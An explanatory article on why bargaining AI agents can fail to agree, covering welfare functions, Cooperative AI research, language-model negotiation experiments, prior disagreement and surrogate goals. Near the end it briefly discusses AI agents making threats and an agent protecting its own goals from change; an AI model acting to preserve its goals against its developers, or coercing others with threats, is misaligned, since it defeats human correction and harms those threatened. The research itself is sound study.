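# The equilibrium selection problem in bargaining between AI agents

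## Why can two capable AI agents that both want a deal fail to reach one?

The equilibrium selection problem comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It arises when a situation has several stable outcomes and the participants must all settle on the same one. Bargaining makes this harder because the participants also disagree about which outcome is best. For example, two firms can fail to agree on a joint venture that would profit both under many different splits of the revenue, because each holds out for a different split that it considers fair.

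Researchers at or near the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), an organisation that works on preventing very large amounts of suffering from advanced AI, have argued since 2019 that AI agents will face the same problem when they bargain on behalf of a person, company or state (the agent's principal). Even if both agents understand the situation well and serve their principals faithfully, they may still reach an outcome that is worse for both principals than a deal they could have had.

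### One game and four rules for playing it

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example, a lopsided version of "Bach or Stravinsky", the textbook game about two people who want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. Each player picks B or S without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's.

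| | Player 2 picks B | Player 2 picks S |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 picks S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both players pick B, neither gains by switching alone, because both would then get 0. A set of strategies with this property is a Nash equilibrium, and both picking S is another. Both outcomes are also Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off. But player 1 prefers B (4 against 2) and player 2 prefers S (2 against 1). A game with several Pareto-efficient equilibria over which the players have conflicting preferences is a bargaining problem. The payoffs the players get if bargaining fails, here 0 and 0, are the disagreement point.

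The advice to "play a Nash equilibrium" does not help much, because the game has more than one. In a third equilibrium, player 1 picks B at random with probability 2/3 and player 2 picks B with probability 1/3. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, yet they choose different options five times out of nine. Player 1 averages 4/3 and player 2 averages 2/3, less than each gets at the efficient equilibrium it likes least.

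So the players need another rule. One natural kind is a welfare function, a formula that scores outcomes for all players together and so picks one. If both players can watch the same coin, they can also agree to let it decide. If the coin lands on B with probability *p*, their average payoffs are 2 + 2*p* and 2 − *p*. The table shows four well-known welfare functions applied to the game. *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the players' average payoffs, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their payoffs at the disagreement point.

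| Rule | What it scores | Both B (4, 1) | Fair coin (3, 1.5) | Both S (2, 2) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | *V*₁ + *V*₂, as large as possible | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | B |
| Egalitarian | the smaller of *V*₁ − *d*₁ and *V*₂ − *d*₂, as large as possible | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | S |
| Nash | (*V*₁ − *d*₁) × (*V*₂ − *d*₂), as large as possible | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | Fair coin |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | distance between (*V*₁ − *d*₁)/(*V*₂ − *d*₂) and the same ratio for each player's best possible payoff, as small as possible | 2 | 0 | 1 | Fair coin |

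The egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules consider only Pareto-efficient outcomes. The Nash rule maximizes the product (2 + 2*p*)(2 − *p*) = 4 + 2*p* − 2*p*², which peaks at *p* = 1/2, a fair coin. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the players gains in proportion to the most each could get, which is 4 for player 1 and 2 for player 2. It also selects the fair coin, whose average payoffs of 3 and 1.5 have the same two-to-one ratio. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules agree here because of these particular payoffs. If player 1's payoff from B were 6 instead of 4, the Nash rule would select B with probability 3/4 (average payoffs of 5 and 1.25), and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would select it with probability 4/7 (about 4.3 and 1.4).

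Each of the four rules has something in its favor. The utilitarian rule produces the most total value, but it assumes that a unit of player 1's payoff is comparable with a unit of player 2's. Tripling all of player 2's payoffs doesn't change what player 2 prefers, yet it switches the utilitarian choice from B (whose total is now 7) to S (whose total is now 8). Such changes of scale don't affect the choices made under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, though the Kalai-Smorodinsky choice can depend on outcomes that nobody is going to choose. All four rules are impartial in the sense that swapping the players' labels leaves the scores unchanged, so neither side can dismiss the other's rule as rigged.

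If one developer builds player 1's agent on the utilitarian rule and another builds player 2's agent on the egalitarian rule, the first agent picks B, the second picks S, and both principals get 0. The agents would still fail to coordinate if the rules were swapped and each aimed at the outcome the other principal prefers, so selfishness is not the cause. An agent that follows the coin does a little better against one that always picks B, because they coordinate half the time, for average payoffs of 2 and 0.5. Stastny and colleagues call it normative disagreement when agents follow different, individually defensible welfare functions, and they also observed it between agents they had trained separately. The wasteful outcome that results, in which each player plays its part of a different equilibrium, is called miscoordination.

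Some games with several equilibria are easier to settle. In the ordinary version of Bach or Stravinsky, the payoffs are 3 and 2 if both pick B, and 2 and 3 if both pick S. The game is symmetric, meaning that whenever the players can attain payoffs (*a*, *b*), they can also attain (*b*, *a*). A fair coin toss between the two outcomes gives each player an expected payoff of 2.5, and it is hard to argue for anything else. The egalitarian, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules all select it, and it ties for first under the utilitarian rule with a total of 5. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an obvious choice a focal point. The principals must still be reasonable enough to accept the coin toss, which Stastny and colleagues regard as a minimal assumption.

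The lopsided game has no mirror-image outcome that gives 1 to player 1 and 4 to player 2, so "treat both sides alike" no longer has a single meaning. It could mean equal payoffs, which points to S. It could mean that each side gets the same share of the best payoff it could hope for, which points to the coin, where both get 75 per cent. Or it could mean that each side's payoff counts equally in the total, which points to B. Welfare functions still help to rule out unreasonable demands. If the two equilibria paid (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial rule would favour the second, which has a lower total, is more unequal and leaves the worse-off player with less. This still leaves several reasonable options, and reasonable people can build agents that disagree about which to choose.

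### From explanations of war to AI

Much of this work goes back to Clifton's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020, though usually cited as 2019). It covers "cooperation failure" among actors equipped with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton uses "cooperation failure" for a broad class of potentially catastrophic inefficiencies, including destructive conflict, coercion and social dilemmas that destroy value over long periods. These are losses that the parties could all have avoided, and Clifton expects them to grow with the parties' power.

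The agenda borrows heavily from political scientists who asked why rational states ever go to war when a settlement on the same terms would spare both sides the losses of fighting. James Fearon gave three answers in 1995. The states may be unable to commit credibly to a peaceful settlement. They may have private information about their strength and incentives to misrepresent it. Or the stakes may be indivisible, like a holy site that neither side will share.

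Robert Powell's reply to the third answer, indivisible stakes, is that the two sides can hold a lottery instead of fighting, and the equilibrium selection problem arises within this reply. Take a territory worth 10 to each of two countries, and a war that the first country would win with probability 0.6 and that would mean a loss of 2 for each side. War is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 to the first country and 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2 to the second. If they instead award the whole territory by a lottery with the same odds, perhaps run on a war simulator that both trust, the lottery is worth 6 to the first and 4 to the second, so each country is better off by 2. Clifton concludes that indivisible stakes are a less plausible cause of war than the other two.

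But the same arithmetic shows that both countries would do better with any lottery that gives the first country between a 40 and an 80 per cent chance than with war. The simulator's 60 per cent falls in that range, but so does the 50 per cent that a negotiator would ask for if they thought military strength should not count. Powell's argument shows that a peaceful bargain exists, but not how two parties with different ideas of fairness would settle on the same one.

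Clifton noticed this difficulty in one of the agenda's own proposals. Imagine two agents that can each commit to carrying out a threat unless the other gives up a prize. If both do so, both carry out their threats. A more careful agent could commit to carrying out its threat only if the other refuses a particular split of the prize. Many splits would leave both agents better off than if they had both made the original all-or-nothing threats, so the agents need a bargaining solution, such as Nash's or Kalai and Smorodinsky's, to select one. If both use the same solution, neither carries out its threat. Clifton calls the scheme brittle because it fails if they use different solutions.

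### Deployment as a move in a game

A few months later, Clifton (2020) built a general model of this difficulty in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*. The players are now the principals, and each makes one move, deploying a learning algorithm that acts on its behalf for the rest of time. Clifton deliberately makes the unrealistic assumption that each agent's reward function perfectly captures what its principal values. This rules out alignment failures, so anything that goes wrong in the model is a failure of coordination.

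*Towards cooperation in learning games* (Clifton and Riché, 2020) distinguishes the "base game", which the deployed agents play, from the "learning game", in which their principals choose which algorithms to deploy. A pair of algorithms is a "learning equilibrium" if neither principal could have earned a higher long-run reward by deploying a different algorithm while the other principal's stayed the same. Ideally, the principals would deploy a learning equilibrium that also maximizes some welfare function acceptable to both, so that the arrangement is fair as well as self-enforcing.

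Such games have far too many equilibria. Clifton illustrates this with a lopsided version of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. The figures in the post fit these payoffs: when player 2 swerves, player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets −1, and when player 1 swerves, player 1 gets −1.5 and player 2 gets 2. A crash is bad for both. The players repeat this game forever.

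The folk theorems, a family of results about repeated games, apply here. They show that any pair of long-run average payoffs can result from a Nash equilibrium if the players can produce it together and it gives each player at least what that player could secure alone (−1.5 for player 1 and −1 for player 2). The players fix a sequence of moves with the right averages, and each threatens a long run of punishment if the other departs from it. The threat makes departing unprofitable for any such sequence.

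Taking turns is one such sequence. Player 1 then averages (5 − 1.5)/2 = 1.75 and player 2 averages (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5. Although turn-taking sounds fair, player 2 may point out that player 1 gets more than three times as much. If player 1 instead swerves twelve times for every seven times that player 2 does, both average 17/19, or about 0.9. Player 2 might ask for still more, arguing that it can hurt player 1 more than player 1 can hurt it. Each proposal is an equilibrium if both players follow it. But if one agent takes turns while the other follows the twelve-to-seven schedule, each will soon make moves that look like cheating to the other, triggering the punishments that were meant to enforce the bargain.

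It follows that an agent can play an equilibrium strategy to perfection and do arbitrarily badly. Clifton asks the reader to picture two AI teams that each train a population of agents until its members treat one another fairly by some reasonable standard. Within each population everything works. Put agents from the two populations together and the result may be a disaster, because the populations have probably settled on different equilibria. Agreement on a welfare function does not completely remove the danger either, since several pairs of algorithms may do equally well by the same function. Tests of a single agent in isolation, or against copies of itself, would miss all this. (The post's other half concerns agents that start from different beliefs, the "prior selection problem".)

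### Would smarter agents avoid the problem?

A 2022 sequence of three posts from CLR on conflict between artificial general intelligences (AGIs) addresses the objection that very capable agents would foresee the waste and prevent it. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* defines costly conflict as an outcome that all the agents involved like less than some other outcome they could have had. Among agents that maximise expected utility, it attributes such conflict to private information, inability to commit, or miscoordination. The first two causes come from Fearon, and Clifton adds the third.

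Greater capability might largely solve the problem of private information. An agent could make a copy of itself and let the other side inspect the copy, which might report back only what the two need to strike a bargain. Greater capability might also solve the inability to commit, since two AGIs could jointly build a successor system whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Clifton sees obstacles to both. Early systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can do any of this. An agent that stops to make itself more transparent may fall behind a rival. And some facts about a complex civilisation's willingness to fight may take too much computation to determine or verify. These are limits of time and engineering, however, and enough capability could in principle overcome at least the first two obstacles.

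Agents can also fail to reach a deal through miscoordination. Clifton argues that agents, however good they are at commitment and disclosure, will sometimes have to commit themselves while uncertain about what others have committed to. The standard game of Chicken in the 2020 agenda shows how this uncertainty can lead rational players to a bad outcome. Both drivers get 0 if they both swerve and −10 if they both go straight and crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. Going straight is the better choice whenever the chance that the other driver also goes straight is below one in ten. Suppose each driver puts that chance at one in twenty, which may even be a sensible estimate given the evidence. Both then go straight and get −10, although each maximised expected utility given their beliefs.

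Clifton's taxonomy also includes a result suggesting that the ability to make commitments can create a selection problem. Suppose agents have full information, can randomise together, and can make conditional commitments (binding promises whose content depends on what the other party has bound itself to). They can then sustain as an equilibrium any efficient outcome that gives each more than it could secure alone. This helps in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players defect for lack of a binding contract, but it can replace a single bad equilibrium with many good ones, and the agents then have to choose among them. Clifton does think that conditional commitments can soften the problem, for instance if agents agree to refer a clash between their commitments to a further round of bargaining.

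In a 2021 overview of its research, the Center on Long-Term Risk grants that people with aligned superhuman assistants would be better placed to work on cooperation, but gives reasons not to wait for them. Early aligned systems will have to bargain over the design of their successors, so a bad approach to bargaining could become locked in. These systems may also face a fast, competitive environment with little time for reflection. The Center's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) likewise argues that an AI system may try to do what its overseers want and still enter a conflict that they would reject on reflection. How likely any of this is remains a matter of judgement. The arguments show that capability does not guarantee a deal, but they do not show that capable agents will often fail to reach one.

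### Shah's objection

In the Alignment Newsletter, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarised Clifton's 2020 post and agreed that the problems were hard, but thought the post described them in the wrong terms. Shah saw the main issue as that an agent's best action depends heavily on who its partner is, and the agent may not know who it is dealing with. Shah added in the comments under the post that talk of equilibria encourages solutions that work only for ideally rational agents.

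Shah observed that the agents can avoid the worst outcome if one of them knows what the other will do. In the lopsided concert game, if player 2's agent knows that player 1's agent will pick B, it also picks B and gets 1 instead of 0. Only one agent can have this knowledge, though, because if each foresees only the other's original choice and adjusts to it, they swap choices and again fail to match. When only one agent adjusts, it gets the smaller prize, so a principal has some reason to want the other side's agent to be the knowledgeable one.

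Shah's second point concerned the remedy. Clifton had noted that principals, unlike strangers who meet by chance, can coordinate in advance so that their agents know whom they are dealing with. Shah answered that principals who can coordinate that fully might as well deploy one agent instead of two, or choose the equilibrium their two agents will play. Either way, no selection problem remains. The problem exists only where the agents do not know their partners, which makes it a special case of Shah's problem.

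The first part of Clifton's reply concerns the framing. No good notion of optimal play is independent of what the other players do, so something has to select among equilibria, and a welfare function can select one that every principal finds acceptable. Formalizing the problem also shows that it persists even when the agents reason perfectly. The post had made a similar point about a paper on AI systems that play with humans. That paper attributed failures to the humans' departures from equilibrium play, but two flawless players can also fail if they have selected different equilibria.

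Clifton concedes in the post that a jointly built agent would remove the need for enforcement, but doubts that anyone can count on principals to build one, and so looks for solutions that demand less of them, such as agreeing only on the bargaining procedure their agents will use in the most dangerous encounters. Stefan Torges supports this doubt in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021), which considers developers who already want to prevent bargaining failure and can build either one joint system or separate, compatible ones. The joint system looks better from an altruistic point of view, but the developers seem to have at least weak reasons to prefer separate systems.

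Shah seems to describe the problem correctly, since an agent that could predict its counterpart perfectly would never be surprised into a 0, 0 outcome. But the conflict of interest would remain. Two principals who know everything about each other's agents still have to choose between 4, 1 and 2, 2. So do two principals who design a single agent together, because they must tell it which outcome to aim for. Shah's alternative moves the bargaining from the agents to the people who build them. That may well be an improvement, because people who talk before deployment can still change their minds.

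## Can developers agree in advance on a rule, on beliefs and on a model of the game?

The most direct approach is for the principals to agree on one welfare function before deployment and build it into both agents. Clifton's research agenda sketches how this could work for agents that interact over a long period. The principals simulate the policies (complete plans of action) that they could deploy and choose the pair that scores highest on the agreed welfare function. Each agent then follows its policy and checks that the other does the same. It can compare the other agent's moves with the agreed policy or, if it can't see them, check whether its own rewards are lower than they should be or use a model trained to recognise cheating. If it detects a departure, it switches to a punishment policy, so that neither principal gains by deploying an agent that cheats.

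The harshest punishment is "grim trigger", in which an agent responds to a single departure from the plan by holding down the other's payoff forever. If both agents adopt it and can observe each other perfectly, they are in equilibrium and never have to punish. But if observation is imperfect, one false alarm could start a permanent conflict, and Clifton considers the strategy extremely dangerous. A more forgiving agent would retaliate for a while and then return to the plan, as in tit-for-tat.

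Clifton's less demanding version covers only the most dangerous disputes. In those, the agents would score the possible deals by an agreed welfare function, adopt the highest-scoring one, and punish a party that refused it. In other disputes, they would bargain as their own developers see fit. The principals would still have to agree on which disputes count as dangerous.

They would also have to agree on the welfare function. If they already know that their agents will play the lopsided concert game, agreeing on a welfare function is no easier than agreeing on the outcome, since principal 1 will argue for the utilitarian rule and principal 2 for the egalitarian one. A rule for many future games should be easier to agree on, because neither principal knows which side of each game its agent will be on.

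### What happens without an agreement

Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when principals skip this step. They trained small reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from numerical rewards, in four games. Two of the games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, have one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Both therefore do best if each collects only its own colour.

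The other two games are lopsided bargaining problems. One is the concert game from the previous section, played repeatedly. The other is a new version of the Coin Game with two kinds of coin. The players can collect a "cooperation coin" only by moving onto it together, and one of them gains more from it than the other. Only the player of the matching colour can collect a "disagreement coin". The total payoff is highest when the players always take cooperation coins. Under a rule that also gives weight to equality, the less favoured player sometimes takes a disagreement coin.

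The researchers used two learning algorithms. With Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which has no explicit welfare function, an agent adjusts its policy while taking into account how the change will affect what the other agent learns. With approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), an agent learns a cooperative policy that maximizes an explicit welfare function and a punishment policy that minimizes the other player's reward, and it switches to punishment when it detects a defection. Some amTFT agents used a utilitarian welfare function, which is the total reward, and others used an inequity-averse one, which subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards from that total.

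Stastny and colleagues then compared self-play, between agents trained together, with cross-play, between agents trained separately. For each welfare function in the experiment, they measured how far a pair had moved from the disagreement point (0) towards the best possible value (1), and they took the highest result as the pair's normalized score. In the concert game, a pair that always picks S gets 4 out of a possible 5 on the utilitarian welfare function, or 0.8, but it gets 1 on the inequity-averse one, so its score is 1. A pair that always mismatches scores 0. Pairs therefore lose points for wasting value but not for choosing one defensible welfare function over another.

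In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents from different training runs typically cooperated. In the two bargaining problems, cross-play scores fell slightly when agents had the same welfare function and steeply when they had different ones. The LOLA results show that cross-play scores can fall even if nobody chooses conflicting rules. In the concert game, some LOLA pairs settled on B and others on S. Each agent did well with its training partner, but agents from different runs often failed to choose the same concert.

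### Agents that can change rules

Stastny and colleagues proposed "norm-adaptive" agents, which can follow different rules in different circumstances. They gave amTFT a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. The norm-adaptive agent starts with one welfare function from its set. When the other agent doesn't play as expected, the norm-adaptive agent first checks whether the other is following a different welfare function. If so, it draws again from its own set. It punishes only if it detects a real defection. The ordinary amTFT agents lacked this check, and in the lopsided Coin Game they sometimes punished moves that served an impartial welfare function.

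Two flexible agents that choose at random between B and S in the concert game will match half the time. If they notice a mismatch after one round, they lose only one round on average before they settle.

The table gives normalized cross-play scores in the lopsided Coin Game. Rows show which rules one player's agent accepts, and columns show the same for the other player's agent.

| | Utilitarian only | Inequity-averse only | Both rules |
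|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian only** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequity-averse only** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Both rules** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Two rigid agents with different rules score 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 in the other. The likely reason is that one player gains more from the cooperation coins. If that player's agent is utilitarian, it treats the other's occasional disagreement coin as cheating. With the rules swapped, the favoured player would allow the other an extra coin that the other never takes, so they have nothing to fight about. Different rules seem to do the most damage when each agent claims more than the other will concede. (The concert game is less forgiving, because any mismatch there gives both players 0.)

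The agents recover most of the lost score if either one also accepts the other's rule. The score rises from 0.12 to 0.69 if the inequity-averse agent also accepts the utilitarian rule, and to 0.91 if the utilitarian agent also accepts the inequity-averse one. But if no rule is acceptable to both agents, redrawing cannot produce a match. In the concert game, only such pairs failed to coordinate.

A rigid agent can exploit a flexible one. An agent that accepts both rules will follow the inequity-averse rule whenever it meets an agent that accepts only that rule. The payoffs of the concert game show how this affects the principals' incentives. Suppose each principal can deploy either a flexible agent or one that insists on the principal's favourite outcome, and ignore the few rounds that flexible agents need to settle.

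| | Principal 2 deploys a flexible agent | Principal 2 deploys an agent that insists on S |
|---|---|---|
| **Principal 1 deploys a flexible agent** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Principal 1 deploys an agent that insists on B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Choosing how rigid to make an agent is a game of Chicken. Each principal does better with a rigid agent than a flexible one if the other's agent is flexible, and worse if the other's agent is rigid. Norm-adaptive agents have moved the selection problem from choosing a concert to choosing how rigid to make each agent. Principals could agree on a rule for choosing among rules, such as a fair draw, but they might disagree about that too.

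Stastny and colleagues argue that better engineering cannot remove this tradeoff. If player 2's agent plays its part of the equilibrium at S, player 1 can get at most 2, because otherwise S would not be an equilibrium. Likewise, if player 1's agent plays its part of the equilibrium at B, player 2 can get at most 1. So if both agents do this, players 1 and 2 get at most 2 and 1 respectively. Compared with either equilibrium, one player is worse off and the other is no better off. A more accommodating agent would no longer be playing an equilibrium strategy, so some counterpart could take advantage of it. Letting the agents talk to each other doesn't change the argument.

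*ConventionPlay* (2026) also trains agents that can adapt to a partner's convention, but it measures success by the two players' joint return, so it does not address who gives way to whom.

### Do language-model agents behave in the same way?

Stastny's agents were small networks trained on one game at a time. An agent built on a large language model already has ideas about fairness from its training, and its developer can change its aims with a one-sentence instruction. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show some of the same difficulties, but none of those described here tests two language-model agents against each other with different, defensible welfare functions.

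The closest experiment is *Sharing the Road* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), in which one agent bargained over road space for self-driving cars and another for human drivers. Both ran on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. They had five rounds to make claims that added up to no more than the whole road, and if they failed, each group got space in proportion to its traffic. The agents agreed in 32 per cent of negotiations when both were told to take as much as possible, and in 99 per cent when both were told to be fair. When only one was told to be fair, they agreed in 84 per cent if it represented the self-driving cars and 55 per cent if it represented the human drivers.

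The two fair agents had the same loosely worded instruction, so this isn't a test of rival rules, but one result suggests that the word "fair" does not specify a single rule. When Zhou and colleagues removed the agents' background information about traffic and safety, the agreement rate between a fair agent for human drivers and an aggressive opponent rose from 55 to 70 per cent. With the information, the fair agent had cited slow human reactions and the need for larger safety gaps to justify claiming more of the road. The researchers suggest that it took fairness to mean meeting each group's safety needs. Fairness could also be wasteful, since only 73 per cent of negotiations between two fair agents ended with a deal that used nearly all of the road.

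A precise rule may not be enough either, because a model may not follow it. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two language-model agents negotiate over scarce hospital resources. One agent worked from texts on an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or egalitarianism. The other had either no framework or instructions to favour certain demographic groups over clinical need. Even the agents with a framework did not consistently choose the allocations it recommends. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) found that the criterion a model applies depends on how the decision is posed, such as whether the model is asked if a share is acceptable or if it should trade bundles. Two developers could therefore agree on a rule and still deploy agents that follow different ones.

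Without a rule, models often fall back on simple habits. In the negotiations studied in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), both agents asked for equal amounts of a shared resource in 12.5 per cent of rounds. Almost half of those rounds had suboptimal outcomes, because the agents' projects needed different amounts. The rate of equal splits ranged from 10.7 per cent for GPT-5 Mini to 15.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

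Models have also had trouble with versions of the concert game. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4, by now an old model, insisted on its own favourite in every round. People usually learn to take turns. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that even copies of one model can do badly in this game when they can't communicate, because they reason identically and both choose the same role when one of them needs to give way.

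Pairs of different models sometimes find an equilibrium. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the equilibrium a pair reached was tied to a player position (first or second), whichever model occupied it. The favoured option was also the first one listed, so the models may have been picking the first item. Such a habit can solve a selection problem by accident, but a developer could hardly rely on it.

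Language models might have an advantage because they can argue about principles. Stastny and colleagues suggested training agents to deliberate about the axioms behind the different bargaining solutions. One such axiom is that nobody loses when there is more to share, which the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution satisfies and the Nash solution does not. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes that language-model negotiators make commitments to one another based on shared values. How to formalize such commitments so that they guarantee cooperation is still an open question.

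### Agreeing on beliefs

Agents that share a welfare function can still end up in conflict if they have different priors, which are the probabilities they assign before seeing further evidence. This is called the prior selection problem.

Suppose one agent, the threatener, demands something from another, the target. The target loses 2 if it gives in and 10 if the threatener carries out the threat. Some threateners can bind themselves to carry out a threat and others are bluffing, and the target cannot tell which kind it faces. If it refuses, its expected loss is 10 times the probability that the threatener is committed, so it should give in if that probability is above 0.2.

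The threatener can commit. It thinks 0.3 is a reasonable prior probability that it can, and it assumes the target thinks so too. The target would then expect to lose 0.3 × 10 = 3 by refusing and would rather give in and lose 2, so the threatener commits. But the target's prior is 0.1, so it expects to lose only 1 by refusing, and it refuses. Although each agent has acted sensibly given its own prior, the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10, and the threatener also loses by attacking and gains nothing in return.

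Any common prior would have prevented this. At 0.3 the target gives in, and at 0.1 the threatener foresees a refusal and makes no threat. But the target wants a prior below 0.2 and the threatener wants one above it, which also rules out averaging their stated beliefs. If both report honestly, the average is exactly 0.2, so the target could bring it below 0.2 by reporting 0.05, and the threatener could bring it back above by reporting 0.4.

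Clifton proposes that principals agree in advance on a standard for how well a probability fits data that both sides can see. In a dangerous encounter, both agents would use the best-fitting probability. For instance, if 6 of 40 comparable agents were able to commit, a standard based on squared error would give 6/40 = 0.15, and the threatener would not make the threat. Neither agent could shift this figure by lying about its beliefs. The principals could still argue about which agents are comparable. If most of the 6 were recent models, a principal that expected to make threats would want to count only recent models. Principals would do best to settle this before anyone knows who will be threatening whom.

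### Agreeing on a model of the game

Agents may also disagree about what game they are playing. In *Collaborative game specification*, Clifton (2021) proposes that each agent report its own model of the situation before bargaining. The agents would then combine the reports into one model and apply an agreed solution to it.

In Clifton's example, two agents play Chicken and both try to pick the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. To identify it, each estimates a payoff, and their estimates have independent random errors. Each concludes half the time that it should go straight, so they crash in a quarter of games despite using the same rule. If they average their estimates instead, they will both pick the same equilibrium.

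Averaging the reported models gives each agent a reason to distort its report in its own favour. To discourage this, an agent can refuse to combine the models when the other's report is too different from its own. But honest reports will sometimes differ that much too, so agents that cannot check each other's reports will sometimes fail to agree on a model even when both are honest. Being able to verify parts of each other's models would help.

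Clifton also warns that the method could backfire. The agents might agree on a wrong model, for example one that underestimates the chance of a false warning of a nuclear launch, and set their weapons to launch too readily. Training an agent to write down explicit games and maximize its payoff in them might also make it behave that way elsewhere, which is a familiar worry in AI safety. Developers would still have to coordinate on using the method and on which solution to apply to the combined model.

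An agent that studies its counterpart's behaviour instead of relying on its reports can still misjudge the counterpart's motives, because different motives can produce exactly the same behaviour. Clifton shows this in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* using the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of a pot and both get nothing if the responder refuses.

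Suppose a responder has always refused offers below 20 per cent of the pot. It may dislike unfair offers, want a reputation that will bring better offers later, or both. In one model, dislike accounts for 15 percentage points of the threshold and reputation for 5, and in another the figures are reversed. Both models predict the same choices in every past game, so nobody can tell from those games, however many there are, which model is right.

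Now the proposer and responder play a single game that both know won't affect their reputations. Only the dislike of unfairness matters, so the responder will accept anything above 15 per cent under the first model and anything above 5 per cent under the second. Suppose the proposer gives the second model a prior of 0.9. If it offers just over 5 per cent, it expects to keep about 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 per cent of the pot. A safe offer of just over 15 per cent would leave it with about 85 per cent, so it makes the lower offer. If the first model is correct, the responder refuses and both get nothing.

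Clifton acknowledges that the example is tilted towards a bad outcome. With a prior below about 0.895, the proposer would make the safe offer. But the offer depends on the prior, and more observations of the same kind would not correct it. Agents can reduce the danger by considering many possible explanations of a counterpart's behaviour, though this may take a lot of computation. They can also start from good priors, but developers would again have to agree on which priors are good.

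## Can agents make failed bargaining less costly without agreeing on what is fair?

Principals can't agree in advance on a rule, on beliefs or on a model of the game without settling some version of their dispute. They can instead leave the dispute unsettled and arrange beforehand for failed bargaining to do less damage. Their agents then bargain the same way, and fail as often, as they would have without the arrangement.

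### Deflecting a threat

The idea began as a way to deal with threats. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies the game theory of AI systems, raised it in a conversation with Tobias Baumann, who developed it in the post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. Suppose Bob may threaten to kill Alice unless she gives him money. Alice adopts a surrogate goal, a new goal meant to attract threats away from what she originally valued. She now cares intensely that nobody ever makes a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If Bob believes this, he can threaten to make the sphere instead. If Alice refuses to pay and Bob carries out the threat, he makes a useless sphere and Alice is still alive. Such spheres don't occur naturally, so the new goal doesn't interfere with the rest of her life.

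People can't easily change their goals in this way, but a developer could build a surrogate goal into an AI system. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes an agent that designs its successor to care slightly more about the surrogate goal than about the original one, which gives threateners a reason to target the surrogate instead.

In the threat example from the previous section, the target gave in when it put the chance of an attack above 2/10, or 0.2. With a surrogate goal whose violation counts as a loss of 10.1 instead of 10, the threshold falls to 2/10.1, or about 0.198, so the target's behaviour hardly changes. But when the two sides' priors are incompatible and the threatener attacks, the target's principal loses nothing it originally cared about.

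Baumann argues that the target should still hand over resources as often as before. If it conceded less often, threateners would lose by the change and might punish it by attacking the original goal, which is what Alice cares about when she decides whether to adopt the surrogate. If threats against the surrogate worked better or cost less to carry out, Alice would face more of them. Getting this balance right is hard because the cost of making a platinum sphere and the cost of killing Alice depend on different things, such as mining technology in the case of the sphere.

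Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, shows that the balance is harder still when only the threatener knows what each threat would cost it. In the model, the threatener targets whichever goal is cheaper for it to attack. A surrogate that is cheap to attack therefore draws more of the threats, but it also strengthens the threatener's hand in bargaining. In Baumann's example, the cost of attacking each goal varies from one threatener to another, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the two goals cost the same on average, the surrogate draws half the threats and the target's expected bargaining loss is about 0.28. If the surrogate is cheaper by 2 on average, it draws 92 per cent of them, but the bargaining loss rises to about 1.03. (Both losses assume that the threat is fully credible.)

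Surrogate goals make most sense against catastrophic threats, because the loss they prevent grows with the threatened harm. Suppose the threatener has a 5 per cent chance of carrying out the threat. If the harm is 100, the cheaper surrogate prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 × 0.92 = 4.6, well above its cost. If the harm is 10, it prevents an expected loss of only 0.46, and neither surrogate is worth adopting.

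The threatener must also believe that the change is real. If Bob thinks the sphere is a trick, he threatens Alice's life as before, which leaves her no worse off than if she had done nothing. An AI system might prove the change by letting the other side simulate the system, or its developer could give it the surrogate goal from the start.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, objects that the arrangement is unstable. An agent that truly hates the spheres has a reason to protect itself from sphere threats, for instance by adopting another surrogate goal or deleting this one. Baumann replies that the agent could commit itself to keeping the goal, and doesn't consider the problem insurmountable. A commenter on the post suggests choosing an event that sometimes happens anyway and is easy to prevent, so that the agent has an ordinary reason to keep caring about it.

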